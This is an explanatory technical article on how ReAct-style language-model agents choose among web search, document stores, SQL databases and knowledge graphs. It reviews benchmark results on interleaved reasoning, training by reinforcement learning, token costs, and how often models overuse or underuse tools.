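# Tool-selecting agents built on the ReAct loop: how they choose among data sources and how they fail

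## Language models, tools and data sources

A tool-selecting agent is a program in which a language model answers questions using outside sources of information, such as a web search engine or a company database, and picks which source to call at each step. Many of these agents run on the ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls until it writes an answer. The surrounding code is often short, and the agent's behavior depends mostly on three decisions left to the model: whether to look something up, where to look, and when to stop.

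### What the model does, and what a tool call is

A language model takes in text and extends it one token at a time. A token is a whole word or a fragment of one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the software appends it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. A 200-token answer takes 200 steps. For each step, the model has only its weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and its context, which is the text it reads at that step.

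A language model's weights are an unreliable source for many facts. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems, that the knowledge in the weights stops growing when training ends, and that models are prone to invent facts when a question is new or obscure. Other facts, such as the terms of a firm's private supplier contracts, were probably never in the training text. The model has to get such facts from its context, and tools put them there.

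A tool is a function that the model can request by name. OpenAI's *Function calling* says the developer describes each tool with a name, an explanation of when and how to use it, and a schema of its arguments. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, puts these tool descriptions into the context before the model writes anything, so every additional tool takes up room there. A tool call is structured output containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. The harness reads the call, runs the search or query, and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model doesn't receive the tool's code either, so it chooses between two search tools based on their descriptions and any earlier results in the context.

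If a tool call fails because a service is down, the harness can return the error message as the tool's result and flag it as an error, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes. A search that runs properly but finds nothing useful has no such flag, so the model has to infer from the text alone that the search didn't help.

The harness repeats this exchange until the model stops requesting tools. It usually enforces a budget, which limits the steps, calls or tokens for one task. The trajectory is the full record of one task, from the question to the answer. The controller is the language model that picks each next action.

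### Four kinds of data source

A data source is a body of information, and a tool is a way to access it. Either can change without the other. For example, *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) compares agents that search a fixed set of documents through an index with agents that search the same documents using terminal commands and no index.

Web search has the broadest coverage of any data source. It can find a product recall announced yesterday, which no model's weights contain, but it does not cover private data. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *BrowseComp-Plus* that commercial search interfaces are opaque and the web keeps changing, so two research groups can rarely test their agents under the same conditions.

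A document store holds text such as contracts, manuals or reports, and is commonly searched using embeddings. A separate model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the query the same way, and the store returns the documents whose numbers are closest. A query about price increases can therefore find a clause on "tariff adjustment" even though they share no words. In its plain form, the search returns the nearest documents whether or not any of them answers the question. It can't add up or rank anything across the whole collection, because it only returns a few passages. As Mishra and colleagues point out, it also misses a document that supplies a necessary link but doesn't resemble the question.

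An SQL database keeps records in tables and answers queries written in a formal language, SQL. It gives exact totals, rankings and date-range results over millions of rows, which neither web search nor a document store can match. It can't answer questions about anything its columns don't record. The controller has to write the query with the right table and column names and interpret each column correctly. A query on the wrong column often runs without an error and returns a plausible number.

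A knowledge graph stores entities and the named relations between them, in entries of the form "company A, supplies, product B". It suits questions that follow a chain of relations, such as which gene is located in one part of the cell and takes part in a particular immune pathway. It works badly when the search can't match the question's wording to an entity, or when the answer is in text that nobody converted into relations.

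In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of storage matters by putting the same medical questions to one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with different versions of one knowledge base. The knowledge base covers about 129,000 entities such as genes and drugs, each with a text description, and 8.1 million relations. With the descriptions in a document store, the first entity in the model's answer was right for 61% of the questions. With the graph alone, the figure was 14%. The best result, 70%, came from simply pasting each entity's direct relations onto the end of its description and searching the text as before.

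The scores are multiples of 1/109, which suggests a test of 109 questions. The gap between 61% and 70% is then about nine questions, which is weak evidence of a real difference. The graph's score is too low to be explained by the small number of questions, but it reflects only one way of searching a graph. In that method, the model extracts entity names from the question, and ordinary code then follows relations two links outward, along at most 100 paths.

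### A question that needs three sources

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances has an assistant with three tools: web search, a store of the company's supplier contracts, and a sales database. An employee asks whether the supplier of last year's best-selling product raised its prices after that product's recall. The assistant needs more than one of these sources to answer.

| Fact | Where it is | What the query needs first |
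|---|---|---|
| Last year's best-selling product | Sales database | Nothing beyond the question |
| The product's supplier | Contract store | The product's name |
| The date of the recall | Web search | The product's name |
| The supplier's prices before and after | Contract store | The supplier's name and the recall date |

Suppose the database returns the K40 kettle. A search of the contract store for the K40 finds a supply agreement with a firm named Norvik. A web search finds the regulator's recall notice, dated 12 March. A second search of the contract store, for Norvik's prices, finds a January price list at €14.20 per kettle and an amendment that raises the price to €15.60 from June, after the recall.

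The database call must come first because every later query depends on a name that only the database can supply. The searches for the supplier and the recall can then run in either order or at the same time, but the price comparison must come after both. If the controller starts by searching the web with the question's own words, it will get news of other companies' recalls. If it starts with the contract store, the embedding search will return seemingly relevant clauses on recalls and price changes from various suppliers, and the controller will have no way to tell which supplier is the right one.

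Other errors are harder to notice. The price column in the sales database records what the company charges its customers. The web may show Norvik's public list price, which may differ from what this company pays.

### Three question sets

Researchers test agents on shared sets of questions, and three of these turn up repeatedly in work on search and tool use.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions over Wikipedia that each need more than one document. Most take two steps, and *Locate Then Ask* (2022) describes the necessary sentences as lying in two paragraphs. Finding the best-selling product and then its supplier is a problem of this type. Chen, Ma and colleagues observe that language models are now trained extensively on Wikipedia, so a correct answer may come from training rather than from the search.

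FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The task is to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), only about 12% of the claims need evidence from more than one page, so FEVER is largely a test of single lookups.

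BrowseComp-Plus is much harder. It is based on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose writers made sure that another person could not answer them within ten minutes, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). Chen, Ma and colleagues kept the 830 questions for which human annotators could confirm the supporting evidence, and replaced the live web that BrowseComp uses with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of about six evidence documents and about 76 decoys, which the team gathered by searching the web for parts of the question. Because the annotators marked the evidence, researchers can calculate an agent's evidence recall, the share of the needed documents that it retrieved. *CORE*, a search system from November 2026, runs on all 830 questions.

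HotpotQA and FEVER draw on Wikipedia, and BrowseComp-Plus draws on one collection of web pages, so none of these sets involves a choice between different kinds of sources. They can show whether an agent searches enough and reads well, but not whether it would go to the sales database before the contract store.

### Retrieving once and retrieving repeatedly

The older way to connect a model to documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its basic form, software fetches the passages nearest to the user's question and puts them in the context, and the model writes an answer from them. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) stresses that the model plays no part in the retrieval. This is a problem for the kettle question, which is the only query available but names neither the product nor the supplier. If the first fetch goes wrong,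 the software does not search again. *ITER* (2026) traces a solution to systems such as WebGPT, ReAct and IRCoT, which turned search into an action that the model could repeat after reading what it had found.

BrowseComp-Plus compares searching once with searching repeatedly. Chen, Ma and colleagues first used each full question as a single query. With the best of their five retrievers, an embedding model, the top five results contained 14.5% of the evidence documents and the top 100 contained 47.7%. They then let GPT-5 write its own queries to the same index. It searched about 22 times per question, received five results each time, and found 79% of the evidence. That is about 110 results per question, so the closest comparison is the 47.7% in the single query's top 100.

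Searching more often doesn't make up for a poor index. When GPT-5 used a classic keyword search over the same documents, it searched slightly more often, but its accuracy fell from 70% to 56%.

A model that can search again may not do so. Qwen3-32B, an open model given the same tool and instructions, searched less than once per question on average. It retrieved 8% of the evidence and answered 10% of the questions correctly. When the researchers gave it all the relevant documents, it answered 83% correctly, which suggests that its failures came almost entirely from poor searching. These models date from 2025 and the exact percentages will be out of date, but the results show how differently two models can perform with identical tools.

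Repeated retrieval uses many tokens because each new step sends the accumulated context through the model again. In the medical test by Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, an agent with one document-search tool used about 237,000 tokens per question, compared with 49,000 for a single pass over documents and graph together. In one run they print, the agent searched 13 times for an explanation of prostate cancer rates in California's farming areas, exceeded the model's context limit five times, and gave an incomplete answer.

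### One controller, a pipeline or a team

In the kettle example one model picks every call. That is a single controller, and there are two common alternatives to it.

In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the order of calls in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this a workflow and reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. A pipeline for the kettle question would run the sales query, look up the supplier, find the recall and compare the prices. It would be predictable and cheap to run, but it couldn't answer a different question, such as which supplier has the most late deliveries. Anthropic therefore recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks whose steps nobody can predict.

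Agents have scored modestly higher than fixed sequences of steps on tasks that suit both designs. In tests by Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, a fixed sequence that rewrote the query, searched and re-ranked the results scored 62%, while an agent with only the search tool scored 69%, a difference of about seven questions. The agent's score dropped to 61% when they added the knowledge graph as a second source.

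The other alternative is a team, in which one model divides up the work and others carry out the parts, perhaps one for each data source. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) contains a short argument against it. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context that a single model would read, and *M* the messages that team members write from that context and pass on. Because *M* derives from *C*, it can't carry more information about the answer than *C* does:

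I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the kettle case, a model in charge of contracts might report that Norvik's price rose in June but leave out that both sides had signed the amendment in February, before the recall. The model that writes the answer would then never see the February date. The inequality assumes a reader who makes full use of *C*, but Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that real models often overlook material in the middle of a long context. A team of models that each read less could in principle make up for the information lost in its messages.

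So far there is little sign that a team of agents outperforms a single agent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a test in which both had the same total number of model calls. The team scored 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). In a second comparison, which allowed the team two to three times as much computation, both scored 73.9%. A single agent is also easier to review, because all its choices are in one trajectory.

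## The ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) named the loop of searching, reading and searching again, and gave it its standard form. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". In the paper's definition, written reasoning is one more action that the model can pick.

### A thought changes the context and nothing else

At each step *t*, an agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as a search result, and picks an action *a*ₜ from a set *A* of possible actions, such as running another search. It picks according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), a rule that gives every action a probability depending on the context *c*ₜ. The context holds everything so far:

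*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

In a ReAct agent the language model is the policy. Yao and colleagues then enlarged the set of actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all possible texts. An action from *L* is a thought. It runs no tool and produces no observation, so its only effect is to make the context longer:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought)

A thought can therefore help only by changing what the model reads later. In the kettle example, writing "next, find who supplies the K40" doesn't change the contract store, but it may make the model more likely to search for the supplier at the next step. An agent without thoughts has to go straight from the database result to the next query.

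The 2022 agent had three tools for Wikipedia. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a named page, or five similar titles if the page didn't exist. *Lookup* returned the page's next sentence containing a given string, and *finish* submitted the answer. In the following trajectory, the agent answers a question about the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into.

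| Step | Thought, shortened | Action | Observation, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area, then its elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | An episode of mountain building |
| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name covers two distinct regions |
| 4 | The one in the United States is needed | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
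| 5 | That range is the answer | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | None |

The first thought is a plan, the second is about a gap in the result and leads to a different tool, and the fourth fixes an ambiguous search. A person wrote all five for one of the worked examples in the prompt, so the trajectory shows how the loop is meant to work but isn't evidence of what a model does.

In pseudocode, the loop is:

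```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + question
repeat until the budget runs out:
    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is finish(answer):
        return answer
    observation = result of running the action
    context = context + thought + action + observation
return no answer, or ask the model for one anyway
```

This code doesn't check whether the action follows from the thought, whether the tool suits the need, whether the call differs from the last one, or whether the evidence supports the answer. All of that is up to the model unless a developer adds checks to the harness.

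### The 2022 results

Yao and colleagues tested the loop on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They put six worked examples in the prompt for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. They made the comparison prompts by deleting the thoughts, the actions and observations, or all three from the same examples. Under exact match, an answer counts as correct only if its wording agrees with the reference.

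| Prompt | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning only, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then majority vote if it gives no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, then ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct's gains were smaller than its later popularity would suggest. Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. On HotpotQA, the full loop did worse than PaLM answering from memory without tools. This was partly because Yao and colleagues deliberately made the search tool weaker than the retrievers of the time. The best scores came from combining the loop with the model's own knowledge. In one combination, the agent used the tools only when no answer won at least half of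 the votes, an early test of whether a question needs a tool.

They also labeled 200 trajectories by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each of ReAct and the reasoning-only method. Among ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, 23% were searches that returned nothing useful, and 29% were right answers whose wording didn't match the reference. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. Odd percentages like 47% can't come from exactly 50 trajectories, so the true count must have been slightly different. With so few trajectories, the shares could easily be off by ten points.

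Yao and colleagues reported a frequent reasoning error in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and couldn't get out of the loop. They suspected that the cause was their decoding method, which always chose the most probable token. Repetition has been a known fault of ReAct agents from the start, and it still occurs in current ones.

### Do interleaved thoughts cause the gains?

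The case for thoughts looked much stronger in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it on a countertop. With the best of six prompts ReAct completed 71% of the games, against 45% for acting only. To conclude from this that interleaved reasoning makes agents better, one needs four premises:

- An agent that writes thoughts outperforms the same agent without them.
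- The content of the thoughts, such as a plan or a record of progress, produces the improvement.
- The thoughts have to come between actions, so that each one can respond to the latest observation.
- Nothing else in the prompt explains the result.

Yao and colleagues had good evidence that thoughts helped PaLM in this game, because even the worst ReAct prompt (48%) beat the best acting-only prompt. They also had some evidence that the content of the thoughts mattered, because success fell to 53% when they restricted the thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal. But they never tried putting all the thoughts before the first action, and their worked examples always came from the same type of task as the game the agent had to play.

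In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) examined the previously untested parts by changing only the worked examples. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the other two played 60. The table gives the percentage of games completed.

| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
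|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts before the first action | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced by an uninformative stock phrase | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed actions added, no guidance on what to do next | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions added, with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Objects renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
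| One of two examples from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

In this game, at least, models don't need to interleave thoughts with actions. All three GPT models gained 17 to 20 points when the thoughts came first, and Claude did worse by only four games out of 60.

It is less clear whether the content of the thoughts matters. An uninformative phrase did about as well as real thoughts for the GPT-3.5 models and better for GPT-4, but it lowered the result for Claude, the strongest of the four models, from 34 games to 18. Examples with explained failures, which did have content, lowered Claude's result by just as much.

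The last row is central to the objection. Every model's performance collapsed when it was given two examples from the wrong task type, although the tasks share up to 80% of their actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating similar examples and that the reasoning contributed little. Unfamiliar commands may explain part of the collapse. The original prompt shows the game's commands only through examples, and for heating tasks the replacement examples were about putting objects somewhere, so a model might never have seen the heating command. Still, Claude got extra instructions on how to write actions, and its performance collapsed too.

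The argument also has a gap, because thoughts could still improve results even if success requires similar examples. None of the variations is a plain acting-only prompt, so the original difference between 71% and 45% remains unexplained. The starting scores are also odd, since Yao and colleagues got 78% from an older GPT-3 model on the same 134 games. This suggests that the old prompts suited the newer models poorly.

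ALFWorld is only partly relevant to retrieval. Its six task types have nearly fixed scripts, so one good example is almost a template. A question that needs several sources has no such script, and a plan written before the first search can't contain "K40" or "Norvik", because those names come from the results. The model therefore has a reason to read each observation before it writes the next query. But an acting-only agent reads the observation too, so this doesn't yet justify writing a thought in between. Verma and colleagues restrict their conclusions to planning tasks like those in ALFWorld.

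### Whether thoughts help newer models

*Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had search, lookup and finish tools, and each search covered only the 10 or 20 paragraphs supplied with the question. Plain ReAct reached 60.2% exact match on HotpotQA. An instruction to reason explicitly before every action lowered the score to 57.7%, a drop that is unlikely to be chance with 7,405 questions. On questions that require four linked facts, the two versions scored about the same (42.0% and 42.2%).

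Organizing the notes did help. The model scored 49.9% on the four-fact questions when it had to maintain a list of confirmed facts with their sources, compared with 41.7% when it used a free-form scratchpad. It scored 53.1% when it also had to keep ranked hypotheses and open questions. The versions with lists also had rules for when to commit to an answer and for copying its wording from the source. Liu found that the commitment rule alone didn't help an unstructured agent, but the copying rule could account for some of the gain, since exact wording earns a higher score on the test.

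Results elsewhere are mixed:

- In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a small model searched a large collection for the right tools. A reasoning step before each search raised one score, Match, from 0.316 to 0.331, but lowered F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly chosen tools, from 0.531 to 0.496. The thoughts often just paraphrased the request.
- *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) reports no consistent benefit from forcing a thought before every step in agents that talk to users.
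- On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, removing the scratchpad lowered the success rate from 57.50% to 51.75% and the cost by 32%, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). This is the cleanest recent evidence for thoughts, but it isn't about retrieval.

Thinking can also cause errors. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model reasoned to a confident wrong answer without calling the tool it needed, or rewrote a neutral query to confirm an existing assumption. In another case, the model concluded that it couldn't access an online document and stopped without searching.

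Other experiments delete thoughts after the model has written them, which tests the 2022 definition's claim that a thought matters because it stays in the context. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on tool-use tasks lasting two to eight user turns, removing the reasoning from all earlier turns but keeping the calls and results. The effect ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3, depending on the model, and model size didn't explain the difference. *DeepTool* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning helped on all seven of its benchmarks. By contrast, *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) found that deleting all past thinking cut the input by 63.6% and scored about as well as choosing carefully which thoughts to delete.

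Li and colleagues deleted reasoning only from earlier turns, because model providers reject requests that drop it from the current turn. A search agent that answers one question does all its searching within one turn, so it would have lost nothing in their test. The large losses are a concern for assistants that answer follow-up questions.

Developers often justify ReAct on grounds other than better tool selection. *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark with up to 328 tools per domain, runs every model in a ReAct loop because the loop has no planner of its own, so scores reflect the model more than the harness. It also gives as a reason that explicit reasoning improves tool selection. On the evidence above, whether it does depends on the model and what it writes in its reasoning.

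### From text patterns to trained tool use

In the 2022 version, the model wrote "search[High Plains]" as ordinary text, and the harness had to recognize the pattern. A missing bracket could make the step fail. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach fragile and describes how typed tool calls replaced it, followed by the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Some agents still use the old format. The prompt in *DeReAct* (2026) requires exactly one thought and one action per response, both as text.

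Many current models also produce reasoning before each response without a ReAct prompt, though developers can't always read it. In Li and colleagues' comparison of providers, OpenAI encrypts the reasoning, Anthropic shows a summary and encrypts the full text, and DeepSeek returns it in plain text. When models alternate this built-in reasoning with tool calls, which *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) calls "interleaved thinking", they are running a ReAct loop.

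Models now learn through training much of what they used to pick up from worked examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues had already tried a simple form of this, training smaller PaLM models to reproduce 3,000 ReAct trajectories that ended in correct answers. The trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model.

Search-R1, a system from 2025, made reinforcement learning a common way to train search agents. It needs no trajectories to copy. The model attempts a question, writing reasoning and search queries as it goes, and a rule compares its final answer with the reference. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more probable. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MTA-Agent*, used a recent version of this recipe for agents that answer questions about images. The model made eight attempts at each question, with up to six steps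 in each, and a second language model judged the answers. In simplified form, training increases this sum for each attempt:

Σᵢ *m*ᵢ · *R* · log π(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the trajectory, and *R* measures how much better the trajectory scored than the model's other attempts at the same question. The mask *m*ᵢ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from a tool. Without the mask, the model would also learn to imitate search results. Because *R* is the same for the whole trajectory, a wasted call in a successful one gets as much credit as the call that found the answer.

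Training made the agent search more and answer more accurately. The average number of steps rose from 2.27 to 4.28, and the share of questions on which the agent used web search rose from 72% to 99%. The 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 40.85% to 54.63%. The agent learned to search this way from rewards for correct answers, without anyone specifying a search strategy. The habit is now stored in the model's weights, which makes Verma and colleagues' finding about worked examples less relevant to agents trained this way.

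Current models can also request several tool calls in one response, such as the kettle example's searches for the supplier and the recall. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six agents and finds that each standard-deviation increase in queries per turn was associated with accuracy 2 to 4 percentage points higher. The association held after adjusting for differences between the agents and how much of the evidence each had retrieved, but it doesn't establish that batching queries improves accuracy, because nobody assigned agents to do so.

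### A loop from 2026

Peng and colleagues trained a search agent that adds to the basic loop. At each step, the model returns one structured record with its reasoning, a proposed action, the result it expects, a flag for whether to stop, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the harness can't read the record, it runs a default web search, which someone reviewing the trajectory could mistake for the model's own choice.

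Next, in an optional critique step, the model checks whether its proposed query is good, whether it repeats an earlier step and whether another tool would be better. It can change the query or switch tools before anything runs. The harness then runs the call and adds the result to the context, sometimes after GPT-5 has summarized it.

Four conditions end the loop:

- The model sets the stop flag with a confidence above 0.7.
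- Two tool calls in a row fail.
- The context grows past its limit, 128,000 tokens by default. The harness then removes the latest step.
- The agent has completed six steps.

In every case, the model gets a final prompt to answer from what it has found. Only the stop flag reflects a judgment about the evidence, and it relies on the model's own estimate of its confidence. The other conditions are limits that the harness enforces however much evidence is missing. For example, the failed-call rule ends the search after two errors from one broken tool, even if the other tools work.

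### The cost of rereading

Resending the whole context at every step adds up quickly. Let *P* be the length of the initial prompt, *d* the number of tokens that each step adds, and *N* the number of steps. The model reads *P* tokens at the first step, *P* + *d* at the second, and *P* + (*N* − 1)*d* at the last. The total is

*NP* + *d* · *N*(*N* − 1)/2

With a 2,000-token prompt and 1,000 tokens added per step, a 20-step run uses 40,000 + 190,000 = 230,000 input tokens. A 40-step run uses 80,000 + 780,000 = 860,000. Doubling the steps multiplies the input by 3.7 because the second term in each sum grows with the square of the number of steps. Input also far exceeded output in Verma and colleagues' experiments, where 134 ALFWorld games took about 14 million input tokens and only 150,000 output tokens, a ratio of 93 to 1.

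Sending calls in parallel reduces the total. An agent that makes 40 calls in 20 pairs adds 2,000 tokens per step and reads 420,000 tokens instead of 860,000.

Prompt caching reduces the price of reading the context. The provider stores its computation for the start of a context and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. This suits a ReAct context, which only grows at the end. In the 20-step example, the provider has to process 21,000 tokens afresh and can take the other 209,000 from the cache. For 40 steps, the figures are 41,000 and 819,000. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the two runs would cost as much as 41,900 and 122,900 ordinary tokens. The longer run is still about three times as expensive because caching reduces the squared term without removing it.

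Cached text still takes up room in the context, and the model still has to find what matters in it. Shortening the text solves that problem but interferes with caching, because any change to earlier text invalidates the cache from that point on. An agent that deletes old thoughts may therefore save less money than the drop in tokens suggests.

The more drastic remedy is to replace the history with a summary. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) makes this an action the model can choose alongside searching and answering. Each search adds a step to the context until the model writes a summary, which then becomes the entire context. Zhu and colleagues warn that errors made in summarizing are silent and that the agent can't recover from them once the original text is gone.

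## Deciding whether a tool is needed

At each step, the controller decides whether to call a tool and, if so, which one. Even an agent with only one tool can call it unnecessarily (overuse) or answer without it when a call was needed (underuse).

Sometimes the question alone determines whether a tool is needed. Any model can rephrase a paragraph without one, but no model's weights contain today's weather or last month's kettle sales, so every model needs a tool for those. For many other questions, the need depends on the model. A strong model may multiply 867 by 671 correctly every time, while a weaker one often gets it wrong. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these cases by whether the model can do the calculation, whether it knows the fact, and whether it can follow a long procedure without making a mistake.

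### A definition relative to the model

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define tool necessity by testing the model without tools. They run model *f* on question *x* *N* times and set

*n*(*f*, *x*) = 0 if all *N* answers are correct, and 1 otherwise

A value of 1 means that this model needs a tool for this question. The paper used *N* = 10 runs, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens so that the runs could differ.

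This test is strict because a single wrong answer in ten runs marks the question as needing a tool. If the model has probability *p* of answering correctly on each run, it passes with probability *p*ᴺ. A model with *p* = 0.95 passes with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so it fails about 40% of the time. More runs make the test stricter. When Cheng and colleagues raised *N* from 5 to 15, the average share of questions needing a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7% on arithmetic and from 22.5% to 31.4% on factual questions.

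The definition also leaves out whether the tool would help, since a model can fail both with and without a search engine. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tests this by running each question three ways: without the tool, with a required call, and with the model free to choose. The first two runs show whether the tool improves the answer, and the third shows whether the model calls the tool when it helps. *AdaSearch* (2025) uses a single answer generated without tools, which takes less compute but makes the label depend more on chance.

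### How often need and action disagree

Cheng and colleagues gave four open models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. They compared whether each model needed the tool with whether it called the tool. The table gives the errors as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Arithmetic: overuse | Arithmetic: underuse | Arithmetic: total | Factual: overuse | Factual: underuse | Factual: total |
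|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 41.7 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 26.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 38.5 | 14.9 | 15.9 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 54.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 | 32.8 |

The models don't share a bias toward or against tools. Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator but underused search. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed it and 31% of those where it didn't, so its calls were worse than random.

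An agent that never calls a tool can serve as a baseline. Its mismatch is the share of questions that need a tool, which for Qwen3-8B is 14.5% on arithmetic and 26.3% on factual questions. Never calling a tool would have produced fewer mismatches than the model's own decisions in seven of the eight cases, all except Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic. This reflects badly on the models, but the measure also has a weakness, because it counts underuse and overuse equally even though underuse will often produce a wrong answer and overuse may only waste a little time and money.

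Overuse can also lower accuracy. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports tests on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Models averaged 0.93 tool calls per simple problem, nearly the same as on complex ones, and tool use lowered their accuracy on the simple problems. Larger models overuse tools too. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, which included sums like 20 + 20.

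A tool can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 simple questions, each with a related tool that couldn't answer it. The models answered 98.2% correctly without the tool and 63.5% when it was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. For example, it could identify an anemometer without a tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected. Each test used a single narrow tool, so the losses may be smaller for an agent with general web search.

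Telling a model that tools are optional helps, but it also discourages necessary calls. In Paturi and colleagues' test, such an instruction raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 38.0% to 83.6%, but it also cut GPT-OSS 20B's tool use from 94.4% to 72.4% on questions that needed the tool. Sun and colleagues got a similar result by telling models that tools were expensive. For every one-call reduction per task, Qwen3-4B's accuracy dropped by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones.

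### Does the model recognize the need?

A model might call tools at the wrong times because it has no usable estimate of its own ability, or because it has one and doesn't act on it. Cheng and colleagues looked for such an estimate in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. They used linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on those numbers:

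score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call the tool, then tested both on questions left out of the training.

One probe easily predicted whether the model would call a tool. Predicting whether the model needed one, with a second probe, was fairly easy on arithmetic and harder on factual questions. At the end of the question, in the late layers that determine the next token, the two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, so a higher score for need did little to raise the score for calling.

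Cheng and colleagues then traced individual questions for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most mismatches, the necessity probe was right about whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite, often even when the probe's score was close to 0 or 1. They call this a "knowing-doing gap", in which the model recognizes the need but doesn't act on it.

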